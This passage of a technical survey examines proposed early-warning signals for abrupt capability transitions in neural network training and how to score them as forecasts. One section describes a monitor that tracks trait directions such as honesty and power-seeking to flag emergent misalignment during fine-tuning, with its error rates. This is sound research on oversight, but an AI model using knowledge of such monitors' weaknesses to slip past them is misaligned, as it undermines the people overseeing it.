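Grokking appears to be far from this limit, because the delay in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* was about as long as this recovery through weight decay. If that is the relevant recovery time, the ratio is close to 1, and the network generalises before an observer could collect useful statistics on its slowest directions.

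### Does the noise stay constant?

SGD noise usually shrinks as the network fits its training data. With squared error, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to its error, so the noise variance falls roughly in proportion to the loss. Suppose a network's loss falls tenfold while its recovery rate along some direction drops from 0.1 to 0.02. If the noise variance stayed constant at $\sigma^2$, the variance along that direction would rise from 5.3 to 25 times $\sigma^2$. With the weaker noise, it instead falls to 2.5 times the original $\sigma^2$, so there is no rise in variance to serve as a warning.

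It is just as easy to mistake a rise in variance for a loss of stability. Halving the minibatch size doubles the variance of the noise, and therefore of the weights, without changing stability. Harder training data could have a similar effect.

The autocorrelation is safer because a change in the strength of the noise doesn't affect it, as long as successive random kicks are independent. Another option is to estimate the strength of the noise separately from the total variability, as Brock and Carpenter (2012) do in *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown*. This shows whether the system is weakening or the noise is growing. In a training run, researchers could measure the noise directly by comparing gradients from different minibatches at the same weights.

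### Does the measurement respond to the weakening direction?

Developers monitor the training loss more closely than any other quantity, but it is a poor choice for this purpose. A deviation $x$ along a direction with curvature $h$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$ to the loss. As the curvature falls, the average of $x^2$ grows in proportion to $1/h$, so the average contribution to the loss stays nearly the same, and the loss fluctuations last longer without getting larger. When $k$ falls from $0.1$ to $0.02$, the variance of the weight rises almost fivefold, but its average contribution to the loss falls by about 4%.

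Other directions can also hide the change. Suppose a measurement adds up 1,000 independent directions with $k = 0.1$, and $k$ falls to 0.02 in one of them. The total variance rises by 0.4%, but an estimate of that variance from 1,000 steps is only accurate to within about 14%. A large model has far more than 1,000 directions, so an observer would need to know roughly which ones to measure.

Measurement noise weakens the signal further. If an observer computes the loss on a new minibatch at each step, much of the variation comes from the choice of examples rather than from changes in the weights. When this sampling noise makes up half of the variance, a true autocorrelation of 0.98 appears as 0.49. Using the same test examples each time removes this noise.

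The directions of highest curvature can cause a permanent false alarm. When each training step uses the whole dataset, it multiplies a deviation along a direction of curvature $h$ by $1 - \eta h$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1 and the deviation grows. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the largest curvature in many networks rises during such training until it is close to $2/\eta$ and then stays near that value, while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. This regime is called the *edge of stability*.

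At the edge of stability, $\varphi$ is close to −1 along the steepest direction. A deviation changes sign at every step and hardly shrinks, so by the usual formula the variance is very large. It stays large for the rest of training, whether or not a new ability is about to form. The lag-1 autocorrelation can distinguish this case from an approaching fold, because it is near −1 here and near +1 before a fold. But if the observer records only every second or every hundredth step, the alternation disappears and the value becomes positive. Recording every step avoids this problem.

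### Are there enough steps?

Establishing a trend takes several windows, which at $\varphi = 0.98$, with 1,000 steps per window, means several thousand steps. Grokking on division modulo 97 allowed plenty of time, with a plateau of around 100,000 steps. In one Pythia model, however, the jump in internal states described earlier took place between steps 256 and 512, before the first window would have been complete. Early changes in language models are likely to happen too soon for this method to give a warning.

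Saved checkpoints can't replace a record of every step. With $\varphi = 0.98$ per step, the correlation between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart is $0.98^{1000}$, or about two in a billion. Even a much slower direction, with $\varphi = 0.999$, gives only 0.37. Recording a few quantities at every step takes little storage, but researchers must choose them before the run starts.

### Timing the recovery directly

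Most of these problems come from inferring the recovery rate from natural fluctuations. An experimenter can instead measure it. The steps are:

1. Save the weights at a checkpoint together with the optimiser's internal averages, and make two copies.
2. Add a small disturbance to the weights of one copy.
3. Train both copies on the same minibatches in the same order, so that the SGD noise is nearly identical.
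4. Record how the difference between their outputs on fixed examples shrinks, and fit a recovery rate.
5. Repeat this at later checkpoints and see whether the recovery rate approaches zero.

This doesn't need constant noise or long windows, but it still requires a stable state to return to and a disturbance with a large enough component along the direction that is losing stability. In a network with a million weights, a random disturbance typically has only a thousandth of its length along any given direction. The experimenter should therefore try many disturbances, or repeatedly enlarge whichever part of the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed networks lasts longest. Comparing the networks' outputs is better than comparing their weights, because a network never recovers along directions that don't affect the loss.

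No published experiment appears to have timed recovery in this way at successive checkpoints before a known transition. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*. They disturbed a language model with 77 million weights at ten checkpoints and trained the disturbed and undisturbed copies on identical data. After 200 steps, they measured the difference between the copies' weight updates, relative to the size of an update.

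After a disturbance of nominal size $10^{-5}$, the difference was 0.96 at step 2,000 and 0.04 at step 4,000. For comparison, two unrelated updates of equal length would differ by 1.41. Disturbing the optimiser's internal averages had about as much effect as disturbing the weights, so the test has to copy both. The copies had nearly the same loss, but 1,000 steps after the disturbance, those from step 2,000 differed in their most probable token in about 27% of cases.

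The disturbance at step 2,000 grew instead of shrinking, so there was no recovery time to measure. The network was evidently not in a stable state, which counts against the first premise for this stretch of training. Liu and colleagues didn't link the sensitive period to any new ability. It came at step 2,000, 1,500 or 3,500, depending on the seed, and an obvious next experiment would compare those steps with the steps at which abilities appear. The calm checkpoints all came in the last fifth of the 5,000 steps, when a falling learning rate, if the schedule had one, would also dampen differences.

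Other experiments also found that networks are most sensitive early in training. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025), a disturbance of size $10^{-7}$ at an early step was enough to send a network to a solution separated from the original by a region of high loss. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found the same for very small disturbances at the start of training, and reported that stability kept increasing throughout. A drop in stability that warned of a transition would therefore have to be detected against a background of rising stability.

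In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) disturbed a training setting, weight decay, instead of the weights. They briefly raised or lowered it at many points along the plateau, then restored it and recorded how much earlier or later the network generalised. They trained about 239,000 such branches from 70 runs on three tasks.

In one run, the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 and generalised at around epoch 9,600. Changing the weight decay before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect. After that, larger increases made the network generalise sooner and larger decreases made it generalise later, although test accuracy was still at chance when the change was made. When the change came later, the network was more likely to reach a solution connected to the original one by a path of low loss.

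The change measured about halfway through the plateau wasn't critical slowing down, because the network became harder to divert as generalisation approached, whereas a state losing its stability becomes easier to push away. The result also can't serve as a live warning in this form, since the experimenters had to train every branch until it generalised before they knew its effect.

*Feature Lottery?* (2026) includes a cruder recovery test on a network that learns to sort its inputs into clusters. The experimenters disabled parts of the training procedure and later restored them. The network recovered from failures that had developed gradually, but eight epochs were not enough for it to recover from the two most severe ones. This fits the idea that a large disturbance can push a network into a different stable state. The test doesn't show whether recovery slows before a transition, because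 showing that would require small disturbances at a series of checkpoints.

A sensible first experiment would use a case where the answer is known. In the three-layer linear network, recovery should take about 11 times as long at $\beta = 0.35$, just before the feature collapses, as at $\beta = 0.295$. If the method detects this slowing, researchers could apply it to the image network that lost the ability to recognise digits as weight decay increased. If recovery didn't slow there, there would be little reason to expect the method to give a warning in a language model.

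## General-purpose warning signals tested on small networks

Measuring how long a network takes to recover requires extra training at every checkpoint, and it works only if the network has a stable state to return to. Several researchers have instead looked for signals they can measure during an ordinary training run, without knowing what the network is about to learn. The reported *lead times*, the number of steps between the warning and the abrupt change, range from a few hundred to more than 100,000. But most of the tests used small networks that the researchers already knew would change abruptly. Runs without such a change are more informative, but there are few of them.

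### Losses that move together

Hennick and Corlouer start from the idea that a new ability affects many examples at once, whereas memorising affects them one by one. As an ability forms, the losses on the affected examples should start to rise and fall together, possibly before they drop noticeably. To detect this, they record the loss $\ell_i$ on each of $n$ fixed *probe examples* at regular intervals and compute the covariances over a sliding window of recent steps:

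$$C_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j).$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of this matrix is the variance of one independent pattern in which the losses move together. Two numbers summarise the eigenvalues:

$$\text{spectral heat capacity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k (\lambda_k - \bar\lambda)^2, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2} .$$

The spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues, so it is large when a few patterns dominate. The participation ratio is roughly the number of patterns that matter. Both need only forward passes on the probe examples, so they take much less compute than the LLC.

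Suppose the losses on 100 probe examples fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a long window, all eigenvalues are then 0.0001, the heat capacity is zero and the participation ratio is 100. If all the examples also share a fluctuation of the same size, the variance of each loss only doubles, but the largest eigenvalue becomes 101 times as large and the participation ratio falls to 3.9.

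Hennick and Corlouer's proof for continuous transitions relies on critical slowing down, which hardly shows in the average training loss. Near a minimum of the average loss, a small movement of the weights raises the loss on some examples and lowers it on others, and these changes cancel in the average but not in the covariance matrix of the per-example losses. If the recovery rate falls from 0.1 to 0.02, as in the earlier example, the matching eigenvalue of this matrix rises 4.8-fold. If that eigenvalue is much larger than the others, the heat capacity rises about 23-fold.

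The largest patterns also show which examples move together, and therefore what kind of change is under way. The researchers tested the method on deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly more generally. In each setting, they compared the timing of the signal with that of a known transition. Because all four settings contained a transition, these tests can't show how often the heat capacity rises when no abrupt change follows.

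It could do so often, because gradual learning also makes one eigenvalue dominate. If all 100 losses in the example fall steadily by a total of 0.035 over the window, the covariance matrix is the same as with the shared fluctuation. An observer could subtract the trend within each window, as ecologists do, but this would also remove some of the warning, because the exponential growth of a feature on a plateau is partly a trend.

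The heat capacity also depends on the strength of the noise. Halving the minibatch size roughly doubles every eigenvalue, which quadruples the heat capacity but leaves the participation ratio unchanged, so it helps to read the two together.

The choice of probe examples also limits what the method can detect. In grokking on arithmetic, every held-out example depends on the same rule, so any sample works. In a language model, an ability may matter for so few texts that a random sample misses it. For example, if an ability matters for one text in 1,000, a probe set of 500 random texts has a 61% chance of containing none that involve it, and only a 9% chance of containing at least two, the minimum for losses to move together. A researcher can add texts chosen for a suspected ability, but must then guess the ability in advance.

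### The order of two gradient steps

The *commutator defect* measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Take two minibatches, A and B. Let $w_{AB}$ be the weights after a gradient step on A followed by one on B, and $w_{BA}$ the weights after the same steps in the opposite order. The defect is

$$D = \frac{\|w_{AB} - w_{BA}\|}{\|\eta g_A\|\,\|\eta g_B\|} \approx \frac{\|H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B\|}{\|g_A\|\,\|g_B\|},$$

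where $g_A$ is the gradient of the loss on minibatch A, $H_A$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, and $\eta$ is the step size. Without curvature, both orders would lead to the same weights and $D$ would be zero.

The defect depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature, although Xu (2026) treats it as a measure of curvature in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*. The second form of the equation has two gradients in the denominator and only one in each term of the numerator. For a single weight with curvature 1 on both minibatches and gradients of 1 and 0.5, the defect is 1. If both gradients shrink tenfold and the curvature stays the same, the defect rises to 10.

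The defect could therefore rise simply because the network has fitted its training data. Xu's networks use cross-entropy loss, whose curvature also shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident, and this may cancel much of the effect. Plotting the gradient size alongside the defect would show whether fitting explains the rise.

In the arithmetic experiments, Xu trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. Xu defines the start of the signal as the first step at which the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times the median of its first three measurements. Four of the operations led to grokking, and in all 12 of those runs the signal started 600 to 1,600 steps before held-out accuracy reached 90%.

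The networks never generalised on the other two operations, $a^2+ab+b^2$ and $a^3+ab$, but their defect still rose to 30 to 50 times its early level. In the runs that did generalise, it eventually rose at least 513-fold, so the two groups are easy to tell apart afterwards, but their early curves overlap. Xu concludes that the onset is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. If the failing runs also passed the fixed threshold of 20, then all 18 runs triggered the warning, and it could not show which of them would generalise. Some of the failing runs may have learned part of the rule, though, since their accuracy reached as high as 78%.

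Even "necessary" may be too strong. Xu repeated the experiment at six learning rates, and the same four operations led to grokking at all of them. Three seeds per combination makes up to 72 runs, but the lead-time analysis includes only the 43 with a detectable onset. Many of the others were probably at high learning rates, where networks generalised within about 1,000 steps and the defect had little time to rise first.

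### Language-like tasks and the lead-time law

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) extended the test to two other tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, it takes a string of parentheses and outputs the nesting depth at each position. The SCAN networks had about 1.5 million weights and were trained on 2,048 examples, and the Dyck networks had about 150,000 weights and were trained on 50 examples.

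Each measurement of the defect takes four forward and backward passes, and Xu used the median of five measurements for each reading. Taking a reading every 100 to 500 steps adds roughly 4 to 20% to training compute.

Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 generalised. The defect gave a warning in 11 of those 12, with lead times from 800 to 112,000 steps. Xu doesn't report whether it rose in the run that never generalised. On the Dyck task, 15 of 16 runs generalised. The table of results lists the defect's onset as earlier than generalisation in all 15, although the text sometimes gives 14.

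Xu fitted the lead time $\Delta t$ on SCAN to a power of the step $t$ at which the network generalised:

$$\Delta t = 0.149\,t^{1.18}, \qquad R^2 = 0.990 .$$

The exponent is above 1, which Xu takes to mean that the warning comes relatively earlier in slower runs. The corresponding exponents were 1.13 for the Dyck task and 1.27 for arithmetic. At the slowest learning rate on SCAN, the onset came after 2.6% of the time to generalisation.

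This law is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the lead time is defined as $\Delta t = t - t_{\text{onset}}$. If the onset comes early, $\Delta t$ is nearly equal to $t$, so a plot of one against the other will be close to a straight line whatever caused the onset. A warning that always came at step 1,000 would have an exponent of 1.21 and an $R^2$ of 0.985 on the same 11 SCAN runs. It would also come "relatively earlier" in slower runs, because 1,000 steps are a smaller part of a longer run.

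A useful warning should help to predict when the network will generalise. Across the 11 SCAN runs, the onset does tend to come later when generalisation comes later ($R^2 = 0.56$ on logarithmic scales). But most of these runs differ in learning rate, which the experimenter already knows. Among runs with the same learning rate, there is little sign of a useful relation:

- Two SCAN runs at a learning rate of 0.0005 had their onset at step 1,500. One generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.
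- Three Dyck runs at 0.001 had their onset at step 200, and generalised at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.
- Three Dyck runs at 0.0001 had their onsets at steps 1,000, 9,000 and 13,500. They generalised at steps 44,000, 32,000 and 29,000, so the earliest warning preceded the latest event.

An onset at step 200 is also suspiciously early. With readings every 100 steps, it falls among the first three measurements, which set the baseline. The rise may just reflect the network memorising its 50 training strings.

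The lead times also depend on the definition of generalisation. Xu's main analysis requires at least 98% held-out accuracy in three consecutive evaluations, but elsewhere the paper uses the first step with 95% accuracy. The looser definition shortens the average lead from about 4,700 steps to 800 for three Dyck runs, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 for three SCAN runs. Someone watching held-out accuracy would see the improvement well before the stricter criterion is met.

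As controls, Xu trained three networks on each task without weight decay. None generalised, and Xu counts this as "no false positives". But a false positive would be a control in which the defect rose, and Xu doesn't report whether that happened.

### Does changing the defect change the timing?

Xu also tried to influence grokking by pushing the weights in the direction that separates the two step orders. In arithmetic, this had no effect, and all 27 runs still generalised at around step 3,200. On the Dyck task, a single push brought generalisation forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On SCAN, a single push kept the model from generalising within the time allowed.

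Milder, repeated noise on SCAN led to generalisation at about step 8,500. The baseline runs took between 9,500 and 17,500 steps, so this was about 11% faster than the fastest baseline, not the roughly 32% Xu reports. In the main experiment, runs at the same learning rate took 6,500 to 7,200 steps without added noise, so the differences between baselines are larger than the effect.

Suppressing part of the gradient had a more consistent effect. Xu found the few directions along which the weights mostly move during training, then weakened the gradient in all other directions. This delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. In arithmetic, weakening the gradient by 75% delayed generalisation by 600 to 800 steps, whereas the same treatment with randomly chosen directions changed the timing by less than 50 steps at intermediate strengths. Complete suppression prevented generalisation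 with either choice of directions, since it left the network only 16 directions to learn in. Movement outside the main directions therefore seems to matter for grokking. This doesn't show that the defect is a good predictor, because a network could need this movement in every run, including those that fail.

Two other quantities in Xu's experiments gave early warning of generalisation on some tasks but not others. The share of weight movement along its main direction started to fall before generalisation in arithmetic and on the Dyck task, but on SCAN it kept rising during and after generalisation. One direction came to dominate the attention matrices before generalisation in arithmetic, but only afterwards on the other two tasks. Someone who had seen only the arithmetic results might have chosen either quantity as a general warning signal.

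The third quantity is the gap in strength between the second- and third-strongest directions among the last ten recorded weight updates, and it has the best record against controls. The gap shrank before generalisation in all 12 arithmetic runs and in only one of 12 controls. But the controls had no weight decay, so the shrinkage might only reflect whether weight decay was used. The two operations that fail to generalise even with weight decay would have been a stricter test.

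### A mixture model attached to the network

*Feature Lottery?* attaches a small statistical model to a network's hidden states, the numbers the network computes between input and output. The model describes these states as $K$ round clusters of equal width. It learns while the network trains but doesn't influence the network, and it needs no labels.

Let $\beta$ be one divided by the squared width of a cluster. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with weight decay.) If the clusters are wide, the model fits best with all their centres at the same point. Along a direction in which the hidden states have variance $\sigma^2$, the curvature of the model's loss for pulling the centres apart is

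$$\frac{\beta}{K}\,(1 - \beta\sigma^2).$$

This first reaches zero along the direction with the largest variance, at

$$\beta_c = \frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\max}} .$$

Above $\beta_c$, the shared position is unstable and the centres move apart. In this pitchfork bifurcation, the distance between them grows continuously from zero, as the learned product does in the two-layer network. The proposed signal is the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$, which passes 1 when the clusters become narrower than the spread of the hidden states along their widest direction.

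The mathematics is sound, but the bifurcation takes place in the attached model, not in the network. It can also occur without the hidden states forming clusters. While all the centres coincide, the best-fitting $\beta$ is one divided by the *average* variance over all directions. The ratio is then the largest variance divided by the average, which exceeds 1 whenever the variance differs between directions. In one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the largest variance was about 380 times the average, so a model attached there started far above the critical value.

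The grokking experiments in *Feature Lottery?* fit this interpretation. In 15 runs on modular addition, the ratio passed 1 between steps 34 and 60. Twelve of the networks later generalised, and the average step at which they did so ranged from 1,250 to 38,150 depending on the settings. The other three had no weight decay and didn't generalise within 50,000 steps, although their ratios passed 1 just as early and ended higher than any of the others. The paper nevertheless describes the ratio at step 100 in its standard setting as a forecast made about 8,400 steps before test accuracy began to rise.

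Weight decay predicts when a network will generalise. Lowering its strength from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed generalisation from about step 8,900 to step 147,000, and the timing across six settings followed a power law with exponent −1.23. The step at which the ratio passed 1 hardly changed. The experimenter already knows the weight decay, so the ratio adds nothing to this forecast. According to the paper, the network leaves an unstable state slowly after the ratio passes 1. This would resemble the slow plateau of a two-layer linear network, in which nothing new happens just before the visible change.

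The ratio did better at detecting faults in an image network that learns without labels. When the experimenters removed a part of the training procedure called sharpening, the ratio diverged from that of a healthy run at epoch 2, while the network's accuracy at grouping images diverged at epoch 10. Its final accuracy was about 25% instead of 55%. But reducing the minibatch size from 256 to 32 caused a similar early divergence, and that network's final accuracy was about 70%. The ratio can therefore show that a run is different, but not whether it will be better or worse. The experimenters ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds afterwards, and the comparison requires a healthy run with otherwise identical settings.

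The paper's title comes from a separate result about a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that splits a language model's internal activity into many features. The experimenters scored each feature on how consistently it responded to one part of speech, such as nouns. The tenth of features that scored highest after 5% of the autoencoder's training later averaged 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest tenth and 0.22 by chance. Early scores therefore predicted later ones, in an experiment repeated with three seeds, but the prediction uses labelled parts of speech and doesn't use the ratio.

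### Activity concentrated in a few directions

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over its $d$ directions. If $p_k$ is the share of the variance along direction $k$, the *spectral entropy* is

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k .$$

The measure is 1 if all directions have equal variance and 0 if one direction has all the variance. It is closely related to the head–tail contrast that Bi and colleagues used as an order parameter for grokking. Computing it every 200 steps on 512 training examples adds less than 1% to the compute of training.

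The warning signal is a fall in entropy of more than 0.05 within five readings, and a network counts as having generalised when it reaches 99% held-out accuracy. In ten runs on addition modulo 97, each with a different seed, the networks generalised at step 14,360 on average. The warning came first in every run, with an average lead of 1,020 steps. Since accuracy takes time to climb to 99%, part of that lead may come after the improvement has become visible.

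The average entropy at the moment of generalisation was 0.609, and individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Truong and colleagues also describe this average as a critical threshold that every run crosses before generalising, but at least one network was still above it when it generalised. The value differs between tasks and was 0.655 for the rearrangements of five objects, so an observer would need runs that had already generalised on a new task before using the threshold there.

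The team then used the distance from the threshold to predict the number of steps remaining. The fit explained 54% of the variance, and the 95% interval for a single run was about ±6,000 steps. The much smaller error of about 4% applies to predictions made one step before the event. The reported advance warning of 12,370 steps starts at the first prediction within 20% of the true value, which an observer can't identify at the time.

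The entropy predicted the remaining time better than the size of the weights, a measure of training error, and the rates at which some of these quantities change. The comparison left out the number of steps already taken, which is again the baseline to beat. Remaining time falls by one with every step, so any quantity that changes steadily during training will predict it to some extent.

A plain network without attention memorised addition modulo 41 but still hadn't generalised after 80,000 steps, even though its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, much further than in the transformers. On the rearrangements of five objects, all ten transformers generalised, but the warning rule detected only five in advance. Truong and colleagues attribute the misses to the rule's 1,000-step window, which was long compared with an average wait of 4,380 steps.

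To test whether the fall in entropy affects generalisation, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's internal activity into each example during training, which kept the entropy from falling as it normally would. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps on average (p = 0.044), but all ten networks still generalised. The mixing also makes the training task harder, which may explain the delay instead.

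The gradient cascades that Wang measured on XOR are harder to use as a warning. Their exponent describes how the largest cascade grows with network size, so measuring it requires training networks of several sizes and comparing them at the same stage.

The table lists the signals that an observer can read from a single run.

| Signal | Tasks | Runs with the event | Negative cases |
|---|---|---|---|
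| Covariance of example losses (Hennick and Corlouer) | Deep linear networks, grokking, induction heads, emergent misalignment | Early warning in four settings with known transitions | None among the four settings |
| Commutator defect, arithmetic (Xu) | Six operations modulo 97 | 12 of 12 at the main learning rate; lead of 600–1,600 steps | Six runs never generalised, but the defect rose 30–50-fold |
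| Commutator defect, sequences (Xu) | SCAN and Dyck | 11 of 12 on SCAN, 15 of 15 on Dyck; lead of 200–112,000 steps | Six controls without weight decay; no report of whether the defect rose |
| Gap between recent weight updates (Xu) | Four operations modulo 97 | 12 of 12 | The gap shrank in one of 12 controls, all without weight decay |
| Ratio $\beta/\beta_c$, grokking (*Feature Lottery?*) | Modular addition | 12 of 12, always by step 60 | Three of three controls also passed 1 |
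| Ratio $\beta/\beta_c$, training faults (*Feature Lottery?*) | Image network trained without labels | One run without sharpening; lead of eight epochs | One run with small minibatches departed similarly but finished better |
| Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Addition modulo 97; rearrangements of five objects | 10 of 10 and 5 of 10; average lead of 1,020 steps on addition | Entropy collapsed in a plain network that never generalised |

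## Scoring warnings as forecasts

A useful warning has to appear before the abrupt change, indicate roughly when the change will happen, and not appear in runs without one. Most of the signals in the previous section met the first requirement in nearly every run that had an abrupt change, but so would an alarm that fires at step 1 of every run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, scores warnings against these requirements, first for grokking and then for induction heads in small language models.

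### What the forecaster settles in advance

The forecaster first has to define the event. Xu's lead times depended heavily on the definition of generalisation, so choosing the definition afterwards would let a forecaster choose the lead time. Howe counts an event when a measure of behaviour first crosses a fixed level. An earlier definition set the level at half of each run's own maximum, but it failed on a Pythia run because of a single late outlier.

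Each run gets at most one alarm. An alarm after the event has a lead time of zero, and an event without an alarm is a miss. Howe reports the lead time together with Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between alarm times and event times. The correlation is 1 if runs with earlier alarms always have earlier events, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Both measures are needed, because a rule that detects the event while it is happening has a $\rho$ near 1 but almost no lead time, and a rule that raises the alarm at step 1 of every run has the longest possible lead time but gives no information about the order of events.

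Among runs without the event, the *false-alarm rate* is the share in which the alarm fires. Some of these runs would reach the event with more training, so an alarm in them may be correct. In others, the network has learned something that blocks the ability. To get clear cases, Howe also created blocked runs by changing the data or the architecture to remove something the ability needs.

A forecast also needs an interval, and a 90% interval is calibrated if it contains the event in about 90% of new runs. Howe uses split conformal prediction, which belongs to a theory that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed over decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). In its simplest form, the steps are:

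1. Choose a formula that turns an alarm into a predicted event step.
2. Apply it to $n$ calibration runs and record the size of each error.
3. Sort the errors from small to large and take the one at position $0.9\,(n+1)$, rounded up.
4. Extend the interval by that amount on both sides of each new prediction.

With 15 calibration runs, the position is 14.4, which is rounded up to 15, so the interval extends by the largest of the 15 errors. A new run is no more likely than the others to have the largest error of all 16, so the interval has at least a 15/16 chance, or about 94%, of containing the new run's event.

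This argument requires the runs to be *exchangeable*, which *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines as having the same joint probability distribution in any order. Runs that differ only in their seed are exchangeable, but a run with a new learning rate is not exchangeable with them. The 94% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 15 calibration runs, the interval has a $0.9^{15} \approx 21\%$ chance of covering fewer than 90% of future events.

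The last requirement is a test on new runs, with every threshold and formula frozen before the runs exist.

### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a monitor checks many windows of training, an event follows in 1 of every 100, and the monitor detects 90% of events with a 5% false-alarm rate. In 10,000 windows it gives 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones:

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.15 .$$

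Only 15% of the alarms are correct. The table shows how this share depends on the false-alarm rate and on how often events occur, with the detection rate held at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | Event in 1 of 2 windows | Event in 1 of 10 | Event in 1 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 67% | 15% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Most experiments resemble the column for 1 of 2, because researchers choose tasks on which they expect the event. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per window or per run. If each window has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a run with 100 windows has a 99% chance of at least one. Howe therefore counts false alarms per run.

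Even a very accurate monitor can give mostly false alarms when dangerous checkpoints are rare. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven directions in a model's internal activity, for traits such as honesty and power-seeking, while fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On 468 checkpoints from new datasets, the monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, where the model had become broadly misaligned, and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Nearly half of the checkpoints were dangerous, so about 98% of the flags were correct. If only 1 checkpoint in 100 were dangerous, about a third of the flags would be correct at the same error rates. The monitor fired at or before the measured change in behaviour in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, so some of these alarms may have given no advance warning.

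Little earlier work scored its warnings as forecasts. Howe writes that none did, but two months earlier Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) had reported lead times and false alarms together in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They tracked the probabilities a network gave to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples. They fitted a linear model to short windows of this record and raised an alarm when the model's error exceeded ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows.

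On new seeds, the main alarm rule fired before generalisation in four of five grokking runs, with a median lead of 1,068 steps, but it also fired in six of the 12 runs that didn't grok. A simpler rule with a lower threshold caught all five grokking runs but raised 11 false alarms. On another group of seeds, the main rule caught no grokking runs and raised no false alarms. The same signal ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one with a probability of about 0.93, so a good ranking score is weak evidence that an alarm will work.

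### Monitors that failed when the recipe changed

The grokking half of Howe's study uses 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. Some runs used an altered training procedure, such as one that held the weights at a fixed overall size. These changes shifted the time at which a network generalises by up to a factor of 100 and broke the usual link between that time and the size of the weights.

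On new seeds under familiar conditions, a forecaster that combined several signals had a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay, and raised no false alarms in blocked runs. But when Howe trained it only on ordinary runs and tested it on runs with an altered procedure, its lead fell sharply. The forecaster had relied partly on the size of the weights to avoid false alarms, and the altered procedure controlled that size directly. A monitor that used only the size of the weights had a median lead of zero.

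After the change, a single probe of the network's internal content still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms in networks with similar-looking structure. The best compromise combined this probe with a range of weight sizes in which generalisation is possible, and gave a lead of 12,400 steps with no misses. Howe took the range from earlier work on the mechanism instead of fitting it. Thresholds fitted on either digits or arithmetic didn't work on the other.

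Two other results were negative. On arithmetic, no forecaster kept its false-alarm rate to 5%, because blocked networks showed more signs of progress than successful networks did before generalising. A spectral probe that needed no labels initially had a lead of 34,200 steps, but in Howe's preregistered confirmation test it raised false alarms in new blocked runs and was found to respond mostly to the altered training procedure. Most of the spectral and geometric signals in the previous section have not been tested this way.

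Howe fitted one threshold to a single run without the event, and later required at least five such runs in every group. Five is still very few, because even if none of them triggers an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

### Thirty runs that differ only in their seed

For the language-model half of the study, Howe trained small transformers on an artificial language in which some tokens tend to follow others and sequences recur after varying distances. Thirty of the networks had two layers and identical settings but different seeds. Ten more were trained on the same language without repetition, so induction heads would not have helped them, and five had only one layer, so they couldn't form induction heads. Howe defined the event as a lasting advantage of at least 2 nats in predicting repeated tokens.

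The alarm monitors a *precursor*, an internal structure that forms before the ability that depends on it. Here the precursor is the previous-token head, and the alarm fires when an attention head in the first layer puts at least 10% of its attention on the preceding token. Alarm times predicted the order of events with $\rho = 0.977$. The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the event.

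Because the alarm comes late in the run, most of the time before the event is also time before the alarm, so some correlation between the two times is to be expected. A better measure is how much the alarm narrows the forecast. Someone who knew only the settings would have had to allow for an event anywhere between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a window of 1,750 steps. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before the event, which narrows the window to 300 steps. That is a real gain, although the runs varied little to begin with. The latest event step was 1.31 times the earliest, just above the minimum of 1.3 that Howe had registered for the experiment to count.

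The best training-loss threshold, chosen with hindsight, had the same $\rho$ of 0.977. Its median lead was 50 steps, and in the worst case it fired 25 steps after the event. Howe had registered $\rho$ alone as the basis for comparison, so the precursor only tied with the threshold.

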